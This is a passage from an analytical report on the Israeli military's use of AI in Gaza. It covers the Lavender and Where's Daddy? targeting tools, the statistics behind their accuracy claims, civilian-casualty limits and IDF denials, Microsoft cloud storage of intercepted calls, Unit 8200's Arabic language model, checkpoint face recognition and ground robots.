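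During the first two weeks, officers put several thousand people into such programs: members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank operatives, and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. The army had chosen these groups and had not yet given Lavender sweeping approval. A few weeks later, one source said, the list of people being tracked included everyone Lavender had marked, "tens of thousands". Another source once added about 1,200 names without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen.

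Where's Daddy? may have been simpler than its reputation suggests, because sending an alert when a given phone connects near a given address needs no machine learning. The officers said the army bombed suspects at home as a first option because they were easiest to find there. "It's much easier to bomb a family's home," said A., another of the six. Where's Daddy? therefore probably did more than Lavender's score to determine who died alongside the target.

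The alert could also be out of date. B. recalled that the air force would come at five in the morning to bomb the houses that officers had marked, and a man who was home at midnight may have left by then. Abraham's sources said that the air force sometimes bombed a house when the target wasn't inside, because nobody had checked again. Abraham and Szor (2026) wrote in *'NAZA'*, an essay about their documentary film of that name, that this happened in "many cases", but they don't give a count. The IDF's public statement on its data tools doesn't mention Where's Daddy?, though it covers Lavender and the Gospel.

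### What "90% accurate" could mean

Suppose that Gaza has 1.1 million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A program that correctly classifies 90% of fighters and 90% of non-fighters would flag 27,000 fighters. It would also flag 10% of the 1,070,000 non-fighters, or 107,000 people. Only about 20% of the 134,000 people on its list would be fighters. This share, called the program's precision, is so low because non-fighters outnumber fighters by more than 35 to one.

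Lavender can't have worked like this, since it marked 37,000 people at its peak, not 134,000. The army also drew its sample from people Lavender had already marked, so the 90% it found was a precision, the share of marked people who were fighters. If that figure held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked 10% of the 37,000, or 3,700 people. Its false-positive rate, the share of all non-fighters it wrongly marked, would then have been 3,700 out of 1,070,000, or about 0.35%. That rate is impressively low for a classifier, but it would still leave 3,700 people whom the army might bomb in their homes by mistake.

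But the numbers are still inconsistent. If 90% of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were fighters, the list contained 33,300 fighters, more than the 30,000 in the example. With only 30,000 fighters, at most 81% of the list could be correct. Either Gaza had more fighters, the list was less accurate at its peak than when the army took the sample, or the checkers counted some non-fighters as correct.

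The officers' testimony supports the second explanation. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine started flagging civil defence workers and police officers. The table shows how quickly precision can fall as the threshold is lowered. The table uses the same population as before, but the counts in its first two rows are invented.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision | False-positive rate |
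|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15,000 | 1,500 | 91% | 0.14% |
| Lower | 22,000 | 15,000 | 59% | 1.4% |
| Lowest | 27,000 | 107,000 | 20% | 10% |

In a sample from the strict list, about 90% of the people would be fighters. If officers then lowered the threshold until the program marked 37,000 people, about 15,000 of those would be non-fighters, and the earlier check would not show this. Abraham doesn't report whether the army repeated the check when it changed the threshold.

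There is also evidence for the third explanation. Abraham writes in one passage that the sample showed 90% accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the remaining 10% were not members of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed clerks, police officers and rescue workers, so a checker looking for affiliation would count a ministry employee as a correct identification. The checkers probably also relied on the same intercepts as the program, in which case they would have repeated some of its mistakes about who was holding a phone.

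The check had bigger weaknesses than its sample size. With 400 people and a result of 90%, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points either way, which would mean roughly 2,600 to 4,800 mistakes in a list of 37,000. That range accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for a change of threshold, a loose definition, or phones that changed hands after the check.

Later writers have often treated the 10% figure as a fixed property of the software. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian power, lists a "10% identification error margin" among Lavender's features. Human Rights Watch more defensibly concludes, without giving a percentage, that four of the IDF's digital tools in Gaza use faulty data and inexact approximations.

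### How many civilians the army would accept

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative whom Lavender marked. It had previously authorised no civilian deaths in assassinations of low-ranking militants. On several occasions, it approved the killing of more than 100 civilians to assassinate one battalion or brigade commander.

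The sources differ on how the limit for junior suspects changed. B. said that the nominal limit was 15 in the first week, but officers attacked almost without considering civilian harm. According to B., the army then cut the limit to five, which made attacks difficult because a whole family was often at home, and later raised it again. A. remembered that the limit was 20 for most of one period of service and fell only later. A. and B. may have worked in different places or at different times.

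Three sources said that the army attacked Lavender's junior suspects only with unguided bombs, to save expensive guided ones. One officer said the army usually left a suspect alone if he lived in a tall building, because it didn't want to use a bomb precise enough to destroy only one floor. If the building had only a few floors, the army dropped an unguided bomb that collapsed it on everyone inside.

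The limit of 20 civilians is now the best-supported figure in the 2024 investigation. It also appears in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike. According to GDN Online, which summarised the findings, the order meant that the army could attack rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours. GDN Online also reports that the interviewees included more than 25 people who had helped to choose targets. Some of these people may also have spoken to +972, but not all of them can have.

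The newspaper also reported that the army removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. On a few occasions the high command approved strikes that it knew would put as many as 100 civilians at risk. The army often estimated the risk with "a crude statistical model", as quoted by Daily Sabah. According to The Forward, the IDF told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently acted within the law.

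*Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, an investigation reposted by AURDIP, also supports the higher limit for commanders, though it comes from the same publication, +972. It reports that the army authorised "triple-digit numbers" of civilian deaths when it hunted senior commanders in tunnels. Because the army couldn't locate them precisely, it sometimes dropped several 2,000-pound bombs to cover an area. The deaths in those strikes resulted from a decision to bomb despite poor intelligence, and the army didn't need a score to know that a brigade commander was a fighter.

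A higher figure came out in September 2026, when an interviewee in *NAZA*, the documentary by Abraham and Szor, alleged that the army had approved a strike that risked 500 civilian deaths. The title is Hebrew shorthand for collateral damage. Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA* explains that the army gives each potential strike a "NAZA number", the number of civilian deaths that it deems acceptable. The IDF calls the allegation "completely false" and says there is no evidence for it, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). The claim comes from one person and goes well beyond anything that the Times or the earlier +972 reports described, so it deserves much less confidence than the limit of 20.

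In *The truth about ‘Naza,’ or collateral damage*, Zehavi defends estimating deaths as part of the IDF's careful efforts to prevent them. An estimate can prevent deaths if it leads a commander to cancel a strike or choose another hour, but that depends mostly on how many deaths the limit allows. A strike estimated to cause 12 deaths would be barred under a limit of five but allowed under a limit of 20.

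The army can have killed only a small fraction of the people on the list by bombing their homes in the first six weeks of the war. Some 15,000 Palestinians died in those weeks, by the health ministry's count. Even if all of them had died in strikes on suspects' homes, and each strike had killed only five people, there would have been 3,000 such strikes. B.'s recollection of "thousands" is therefore easier to believe than a figure near 37,000. For the whole war, multiplying the limit of 15 civilians per target by the 37,000 people marked would also give far too many deaths, because the result is 555,000, more than seven times the ministry's total.

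### The IDF's replies

The IDF first responded on the day of publication, denying that it used an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one, The Washington Times (2024) reported. It told +972 that its information systems were "auxiliary tools", that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful, and that no kill list existed. Four days later, its spokesperson Nadav Shoshani defended Lavender as software for collecting and analysing information, according to UPI (2024). The denial is usually shortened to the IDF's description of Lavender as "simply a database", which The Conversation quotes.

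The full version is in the June 2024 statement on data technologies by the IDF. It makes these points about Lavender:

- Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives in Gaza. The IDF regularly updates it and verifies the data.
- It is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and nobody may identify a person as a target solely because the person is in it.
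- It doesn't create new intelligence or issue orders for strikes. It makes analysts better informed and reduces errors.
- The same approvals by an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander apply as for the Gospel.
- The army must weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each strike individually, never for a category of targets.

The IDF denies that its tools choose targets autonomously and that it uses them to strike targets in breach of international law, calling these claims "completely false".

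Within weeks of the investigation, Elliott (2024) tried to reconcile the press account with the IDF's in *Expedient or Reckless?*, and parts of the two accounts are compatible. A database can contain a calculated score for each person. The officers agree that a human approved every target, and B. was one of the people who did so. They would also agree that Lavender was not a list of confirmed operatives, since they complained that nobody had confirmed that the people it marked were operatives. Most of what the IDF said about review describes what its regulations require or forbid, and an army can have a rule against relying solely on Lavender even if some of its officers rely on it with their superiors' approval.

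The two accounts contradict each other on other points. The officers say that the army dropped the requirement to examine the intelligence behind each junior target, while the IDF says that every analyst had to meet it. The officers also say that the army applied a fixed number of acceptable deaths instead of weighing each strike, while the IDF says that it assesses each one. In principle, an army could do both, because a commander could refuse a strike expected to kill far fewer people than the maximum. But A. remembered no such assessment, and said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist."

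The IDF's weakest reply is its April 2024 denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist. The denial is hard to reconcile with the machine in Colonel Yoav's lecture, which ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. Perhaps the spokesperson meant that the software's output is not a final identification, or that the army had stopped using that machine. The IDF worded its later statement more carefully, ruling out reliance on Lavender alone without denying that the database contains a score.

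The film *NAZA* reopened the argument. Abraham and Szor interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. Some of the testimony had already appeared in +972, Local Call and the Guardian, so the film adds witnesses but is not a new, independent investigation.

The IDF's objections to those witnesses changed over the following weeks. On 11 September 2026 it replied that nobody could verify who they were, or even whether they had served. Its officials had not seen the film at that point. i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026) reports that on 24 September a military official argued that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all served in the first and had no access to the others. A week later the IDF called them junior intelligence personnel whose testimony nobody had corroborated, according to i24NEWS's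 *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026).

The argument about stages is serious, because an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name might not know that a lawyer and a planner later spend an hour on the strike. It is a weaker answer to an officer in the film who, according to Abraham and Szor, listened to families in their homes and then gave the clearance to bomb them. A careful later stage also might not correct a wrong name in the file.

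### How much was policy and how much software

The order that allowed up to 20 civilian deaths came on the first afternoon of the war, about two weeks before the approval to rely on Lavender. During those two weeks, the army bombed with great intensity and tracked several thousand people from groups that it had chosen itself. The decisions to treat every member of the military wing as a target and to prefer strikes on homes didn't come from a program either.

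A. gave the example of one Hamas operative at home with ten civilians. If 100 strikes on homes like this killed everyone inside, and Lavender made no mistakes, they would kill 100 fighters and 1,000 civilians. If Lavender was wrong about ten of the 100 men, the strikes would kill 90 fighters and 1,010 civilians. Of those civilians, 110 would die because of a misidentification, and the other 900 would be the families of real fighters. So with a precision of 90%, nearly nine-tenths of the civilian deaths would result from the decision to bomb fighters at home, and more accurate software would not prevent them.

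With a precision of 20%, by contrast, 80 of the 100 men would be the wrong ones, and 880 of the 1,080 civilian deaths would come from misidentification. The dispute over what the sample measured therefore affects whether to blame the classifier or the orders.

Even without making mistakes, Lavender could also have contributed by making the policy workable. In the +972 opinion article *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and that AI supplied the means. Daniel retells an exchange published by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, who was chief of staff at the time, reported to ministers that Israeli aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets,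 and Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets."

Ben Daniel takes this as evidence that the government wanted more destruction than the army's procedures could produce, and that AI made it possible. But the anecdote could equally suggest that the government didn't need AI. A prime minister who doesn't care about targets can order the air force to bomb without them, and analysts could already supply "power targets" such as residential towers by hand.

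The argument is much stronger for strikes on junior fighters, because without Lavender or something like it, the army would largely have failed to carry out the order to attack tens of thousands of men. It might still have killed as many people by other means, but they would have been different people, and fewer would have been killed at home because of a relative's score.

The software also made the work easier for its users. B., who had lost people on 7 October, trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier, and said: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." A soldier who wants revenge may well be worse at choosing targets than a program. But a program that makes killing easier can increase the number of attacks, even if it chooses each target better.

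Some of the harm came from attacks on senior targets that didn't involve a score. The Times described a strike in which the army knew exactly who its target was, a senior Islamic Jihad commander who had escaped an attack in 2014 thanks to the warnings that Israel gave to protect civilians. This time the army gave no warning, and the strike killed 20 members of his extended family, including a baby.

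### What the casualty figures can show

Deaths within families are the casualty data that relate most closely to the officers' account. According to United Nations figures that Abraham cites, 6,120 people from 1,340 families died in the first month of the war. They made up more than half of all deaths, with an average of nearly five per family. The share of whole families killed at home was much higher than in 2014. This is consistent with a policy of bombing suspects in their houses, but also with heavy bombing of residential areas for other reasons. In addition, the army did not approve the sweeping use of Lavender until roughly halfway through that month.

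Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, and the Times used its data to show the effect of the new rules, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Together, these strikes killed at least 2,040 people. They are good evidence that commanders accepted, or failed to foresee, large numbers of deaths, but they don't show how the army picked the targets.

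+972, Local Call and the Guardian reported in August 2025 on a classified database in which Israeli military intelligence tracked individual fighters. As of May 2025, it reportedly listed about 8,900 members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead. These fighters made up about 17% of the roughly 53,000 deaths the health ministry had counted by then, and the outlets concluded that the other 83% were civilians.

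The IDF told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems. It didn't specify which figures were wrong or supply others. The army seems to keep records of this kind, since +972 Magazine also reported in 2025 on a classified army database in which militants made up only one in four of 6,000 detainees from Gaza.

Even if the leaked figure is accurate, the 83% civilian share is an estimate that could be too high or too low. A list of names omits fighters whom Israeli intelligence never identified or whose deaths it never learned of, for instance in collapsed tunnels, which would make the share too high. The share could be too low because the ministry's total omits people whose bodies are still under the rubble, many of whom may be civilians. Intelligence officers may also have listed some civilians as fighters, which would lower it further.

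The 83% figure doesn't measure Lavender's accuracy either. In A.'s example of one fighter and ten relatives, even a perfect classifier produces a civilian share of 91%. The share could be lower with a bad classifier if the army attacked people only when they were alone in the open. The total also includes people killed by tank fire, in ground fighting and in strikes on buildings that no one had linked to a particular suspect.

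The database reportedly listed more than 47,000 people as active members of the two military wings, many more than the 30,000 in the worked example. If the higher number is right, Lavender could have marked 37,000 people and been correct about 90% of them. But if Lavender's scores helped put names into the database, using the database to check Lavender is circular.

Reviews after each strike could settle much of this, because investigators would learn whether the dead man was a fighter and who died with him. The New York Times found that the army routinely failed to review civilian harm in this way. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the IDF denies ignoring the results of its strikes. If it did track them, it already has the data to calculate how often Lavender was wrong.

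## Language models, speech and face recognition, and commercial cloud services

The Gospel and Lavender both use information from intercepted phone calls, which other software must first turn into searchable text. Unit 8200 used to keep only the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, because its own servers had no room for more. From 2022 it rented space on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and began to store the calls of millions, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. This August 2025 investigation, conducted with Local Call and the Guardian, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. Several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

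By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, which the outlets equate to about 200 million hours of audio. That conversion assumes 128 kilobits per second, roughly the quality of a music file. Ordinary phone audio needs half of that or less, so the same space could hold at least 400 million hours. However, some of the data may not be audio, and dozens of army units rent space from Microsoft. Even a tenth of the outlets' estimate, 20 million hours, would take 1,000 people ten years to listen to full-time.

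### From a phone call to a suspect's file

The army therefore uses programs to transcribe the calls and translate them from Arabic into Hebrew. In an investigation by the news agency AP, published in February 2025, an intelligence officer said that Azure was useful for searching the resulting text. It could find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document, or pick out people giving each other directions. The army's own systems could then help locate those people. Unit 8200 also has a system called "noisy message", which rates how dangerous Palestinians' text messages seem.

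Errors can enter at each step. A transcription program predicts words partly from the sounds and partly from which words usually follow one another, so it does worse on dialects that were rare in its training data. It can also produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke. OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in its transcription model Whisper, though the company data that AP saw doesn't show which OpenAI models the Israeli army used.

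Machine translation also introduces errors. The Arabic word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher also means "payment". An officer told AP that a program once chose the wrong meaning and that the person checking the translation missed it at first. The officer happened to be there and noticed the error, which could have put people who had talked about payments on target lists.

As with Lavender, even a small error rate matters when innocent cases far outnumber relevant ones. If 10,000 calls mention a payment and ten mention a launcher grip, mistranslating "payment" as "grip" in 1% of the payment calls adds 100 innocent calls to the results of a search for the grip.

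The results then go into people's files. The same officer found that the only incriminating evidence in several people's profiles was an Excel spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 students. Translation software did not cause the mistake of treating a school document as a sign of militancy, and a careful reader could have caught it in seconds. But a profile displays a call's time and participants first, and checking the original audio or a translated transcript takes an extra step.

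The IDF told AP that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated conversation used to identify a target. That review can't catch errors in a call that the software garbled so badly that no search found it. Some critics think Unit 8200 already relied too much on such software before 7 October. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) quotes the writer Ran Heilbrunn's charge that the unit had convinced itself that speech-to-text programs and Google could "substitute for fluency in Arabic".

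### Unit 8200's own language model

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Israeli military intelligence set up a team to look for military uses. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, recalled the early hopes in a 2024 lecture: "Wow, now we'll replace all intelligence officers with [AI] agents". The lecture got little attention until March 2025, when the same three outlets reported on the project in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

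The team stalled at first because OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit install it on its offline network. The available models also couldn't handle the Arabic dialects people speak on the phone, only the formal Arabic of newspapers and books. Engineers couldn't fix that with text from the internet, which contains hardly any transcripts of private calls or WhatsApp chats, but Unit 8200 had millions of them. A security source said that even a call in which someone says they are waiting outside a school was "gold" for training.

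According to one source, the unit trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, which it obtained partly through surveillance. The Jerusalem Post reports that the material included Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic. At 150 words a minute, 100 billion words would take about 11 million hours to speak. General-purpose models are trained on much more text. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, on about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

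During the war, the unit gained the expertise it had lacked when specialists from Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Israeli company AI21 Labs joined as reservists. AI21's co-founder Ori Goshen confirmed that some of the company's employees had worked on the project. Goshen thinks such a model is mainly useful for combining information scattered across many sources. An officer could ask it whether two people had ever met, instead of guessing keywords.

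Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and in March 2025 the outlets couldn't establish whether the army had begun using it. A month later The New York Times reported that intelligence officers were already working with an Arabic chatbot, which was probably this model or an early version of it. Officers told the newspaper that it misunderstood some slang and some English words written in Arabic letters, and had returned pictures of pipes when they wanted guns. Officers who knew the dialects had to correct its work, but it still made research much faster.

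A chatbot's mistakes can be harder to notice than a search engine's. A search for a meeting between two men returns the calls that mention it, and an officer can read them. A chatbot might answer that the men met in March. Unless it attaches the calls it relied on, the officer has only a fluent sentence that may be false. Goshen conceded that these models often give answers that make no sense. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called them "guessing machines" whose guesses could incriminate people. Campbell also objected to the training, which used the private conversations of people not suspected of a crime.

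Israeli intelligence sources were less worried about accuracy in the West Bank than about the number of arrests there. Unit 8200 already has smaller language models that transcribe, translate and sort calls, including one that looks for words that indicate "troublemaking". Commanders can now read intercepts in Hebrew without going through the unit's language centres, and choose whom to arrest from a growing list. One source said people were sometimes arrested only because a division commander wanted 100 arrests a month. Israel can hold people in administrative detention without charge for renewable six-month periods, and several sources said a vague suspicion was often enough. A perfectly accurate model would lead to more of these arrests, because it would find more angry remarks.

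The sources say that the smaller models have significantly increased arrests, but give no figures separating the software's effect from that of wartime orders. The outlets themselves infer that the large model will increase arrests further. The IDF declined to answer detailed questions and said that a "rigorous process led by professionals" governs its use of technology.

### The strike on Ibrahim Biari

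The army can also use a call to locate the speaker. In October 2023 it was searching for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in Jabalia, in northern Gaza, whom it accused of helping to plan the 7 October attack. Intelligence officers believed he was hiding in the tunnels but couldn't find out where.

The New York Times reported in April 2025, citing three Israeli and American officials, that Unit 8200's engineers then added AI to an audio tool and tried it on Biari's calls. Engineers had developed the tool about a decade earlier, but the army had never used it in battle. It gave an approximate location for the calls. On 31 October the air force bombed that area, killing Biari and, according to Airwars, more than 125 civilians.

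The IDF said at the time that the strike had also killed dozens of fighters and that tunnels had collapsed under nearby buildings. Hamas denied that any of its commanders had been there. The same day, a CNN presenter asked IDF spokesperson Richard Hecht about the many civilians in the area, and he called it "the tragedy of war".

The tool's margin of error matters in a place as crowded as Jabalia. Before the war, the United Nations counted about 116,000 registered residents in the refugee camp's 1.4 square kilometres. At that density, a circle with a radius of 100 metres contains about 2,600 people, and one with a radius of 50 metres about 650. A modest gain in accuracy could therefore save many lives, although many residents had fled by the end of October and the tool's real margin isn't public. Two Israeli officers told the Times that engineers later refined the tool to locate people more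 precisely. The army also used it, with maps of the tunnels, to look for hostages.

The officials said the software worked, and nobody has suggested that it identified the wrong man. It may still have contributed to the deaths, because the army might not have bombed Jabalia that day without a rough location for Biari. Commanders could also have waited for better information, at the risk of losing him.

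### Face recognition at checkpoints

In autumn 2023 the army put cameras at checkpoints on the road Palestinians took to flee from northern to southern Gaza. The New York Times described the system in March 2024, relying mostly on anonymous intelligence officers. Military intelligence first used face recognition to look for Israeli hostages and later for people with ties to Hamas. The software came from Corsight, an Israeli company. When it worked poorly on grainy footage or partly covered faces, some officers used Google Photos, where they had uploaded pictures of people they were looking for. Google replied that the product is free to the public and doesn't identify unknown people in photographs.

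The officers said the technology sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas members. In the newspaper's April 2025 report, two officers added that soldiers had arrested and interrogated Palestinians because of such mistakes. Neither report gives a number.

Some false matches are almost unavoidable when a program compares every passer-by with a long list of faces. Even if the program confused two strangers only once in a million comparisons, each innocent person who walked past would have about a 1% chance of matching someone on a list of 10,000. If 100,000 people passed, the soldiers would get about 1,000 false alarms. They can compare the photographs themselves, but the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues suggests that people miss many of a program's convincing mistakes.

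A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest if the person was wrongly put on a wanted list, and better cameras would not prevent that. In November 2023 soldiers at a checkpoint called the poet Mosab Abu Toha out of a crowd by name, blindfolded him and took him away for interrogation. Officers told the Times that the cameras had identified him and that his name was on a list of wanted people. Abu Toha, who denies any link to Hamas, says that soldiers beat him before they released him two days later.

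### What the army bought from Microsoft and OpenAI

In January 2025 +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that Microsoft's sales of cloud and AI services to the army had soared during the war. A month later Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, a shorter version of the AP investigation, gave further figures from internal company data:

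- In March 2024 the army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher than before the 7 October attack.
- The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes).
- Its use of Microsoft's computing capacity rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

The first figure has attracted the most attention but is the hardest to interpret, because it depends on how little AI the army used before the war. Microsoft had made OpenAI's models generally available on Azure only in January 2023, and many customers' use grew quickly from almost nothing. The much smaller rises in storage and computing suggest that AI had been a minor part of the account. The ratio does show that the army adopted these tools widely within six months, mostly during its heaviest fighting in Gaza. The data also show heavy use of transcription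 and translation.

The full AP report also describes a three-year contract between Microsoft and the defence ministry. It began in 2021 and was worth $133 million, which made Israel the company's second-largest military customer after the United States. The army had at least 635 separate subscriptions, some under names such as "8200". In a 2024 presentation, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's computing centre, said that the war had strained its own servers, and displayed the logos of Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

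OpenAI told AP that it has no partnership with the Israeli military, which bought its models through Azure. It said its policies forbid customers to use its products to develop weapons or harm people. But about a year earlier it had replaced its ban on military use with terms that allow "national security use cases that align with our mission". Microsoft declined to comment. The IDF would not discuss American products, and said its AI tools produce targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy".

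AP could not trace any particular death to a commercial product. It investigated an Israeli strike on a car in southern Lebanon in November 2023 that killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer said AI had probably helped to pinpoint a house that the car later left, and that the error could have happened at any stage. A second source confirmed the strike was a mistake. The IDF denied using AI during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped to select the target.

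### Microsoft's review and the cut-off of September 2025

Microsoft first responded at length in May 2025. It acknowledged that it had sold AI to the Israeli military (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*). But it said that interviews with dozens of employees and a review of documents had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025).

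The investigation into the stored phone calls came out on 6 August. Its sources said that Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a meeting in late 2021, and that engineers from both sides then built a separate area in Azure for the unit. Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza, and that the recordings were often a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Other sources said that the project had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

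Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The IDF said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data.

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, for which it hired the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had therefore disabled certain subscriptions. These findings are hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial, unless the IDF meant only that Microsoft's staff did not handle the data. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource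 Centre's summary of the Guardian's report, Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms of service.

The cut-off was only partial. Smith said that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and the company has not disclosed how many of the ministry's hundreds of subscriptions it disabled. Microsoft was still supplying the ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, when it published its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. KIRO 7 reported in *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) that campaigners were still demanding a complete break that August.

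Covington's findings did not change between September and June. But neither the law firm nor Microsoft looked at the ministry's files, because Microsoft treats customers' content as private. They examined invoices, emails and other business records, which can show how much storage a customer rents but not whether an officer used a recording to plan an air strike. The Decoder makes the same criticism and notes that the report doesn't mention staff departures at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary.

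Staff at the subsidiary may have known more than the head office. An intelligence source told the outlets that nobody formally explained the project to the subsidiary's executives, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", since the unit needed a lot of space for audio files. Some of the engineers were veterans of Unit 8200. Two of the five changes Microsoft announced in June seem to address this. It will review how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries and give staff more ways to report concerns. It will also strengthen its checks before signing national security contracts.

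### What dependence on suppliers means for the IDF

In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws require companies to check for human rights violations in their supply chains, and that courts might order suppliers to restrict their services to Israel. It added that the Netherlands, where much of the data would go, was preparing a similar law. Some members of Unit 8200 disliked storing secrets abroad, and one source said that buying servers would have cost much less. Sariel still moved the data to Microsoft's cloud. Press coverage and pressure from employees and investors later led Microsoft to restrict its services before any court ordered it to.

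The immediate damage seems to have been small. Berger cites military officials who told Israeli media that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data, and that the IDF had lost no operational capability. The officials had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the unit had seven weeks' warning between the article and the cut-off. A supplier that cut off service overnight during a war could do much more harm.

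In its final report, Microsoft mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor, which the Guardian identified as Amazon. Amazon and Google have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a contract worth $1.2 billion. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that this contract forbids the two companies to cut Israel off, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. If so, Nimbus protects the army much better than its arrangement with Microsoft did, though a contract under Israeli law might not hold against an order from an American or European court.

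Berger expects security agencies to rely less on private firms, especially foreign ones, if such withdrawals become common. This would be a large undertaking for the IDF. According to Israel Hayom (2025), the IDF uses Microsoft for storage, office software, cybersecurity and programming tools, and Dembinsky's presentation suggests that the military's own servers couldn't have handled the wartime load.

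Recordings are also much easier to replace than AI services. Unit 8200 could copy its files before Microsoft closed the account, but it could not copy a translation model that it rented and that ran on Microsoft's computers. To protect itself from such a withdrawal, a military needs models it can run on its own machines, and the chips and engineers to keep them working. Unit 8200's Arabic model is the clearest example of this approach. The unit began developing it partly because OpenAI had turned the unit down.

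There is little public evidence that the IDF reduced its dependence in 2026. It did create an AI division in its communications and cyber defence directorate that year, but has not publicly linked the decision to Microsoft's withdrawal.

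## Drones and ground robots in Gaza

The IDF's ground forces also depended on foreign products. They had few small drones when the war began, and many of the ones they later flew over Gaza were Chinese camera drones made by DJI and Autel. The army also sent robots into tunnels, unmanned bulldozers into streets, and old troop carriers full of explosives up to buildings. Soldiers steered nearly all the machines that journalists have described in any detail, and soldiers or their commanders chose the targets.

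### Looking into buildings and tunnels

Quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, can fly ahead of infantry into flats and tunnels. Early in the war the army adapted dozens of drones for this work and armed some of them, according to Ynetnews' *IDF introduces array of unmanned weapons in Gaza war*. Yahalom, the engineering corps' commando unit, led the search of the tunnels, where hostages might be held.

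Calcalist's *Robots of war*, from August 2024, describes the MTGR, a small robot that climbs stairs, sends back video from all around it and checks tunnels for explosives. It also describes the Rooster, a drone inside a metal cage that can roll along the floor where there is no room to hover. The Rooster flies for at most 15 minutes, but rolling lets it work for up to an hour and a half, according to its maker's figures in The Jerusalem Post.

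Operators steer these robots with a touchscreen or joystick while watching live video. Some automation is useful underground, where radio signals fade quickly and GPS doesn't work. According to Breaking Defense's *Israeli official says Gaza conflict was ‘first robotics war’* (2025), Yaron Sarig of the defence ministry said the army's systems could work without GPS. He also said AI had improved the detection and tracking of Hamas fighters, but gave no measurements.

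### Drones that attack

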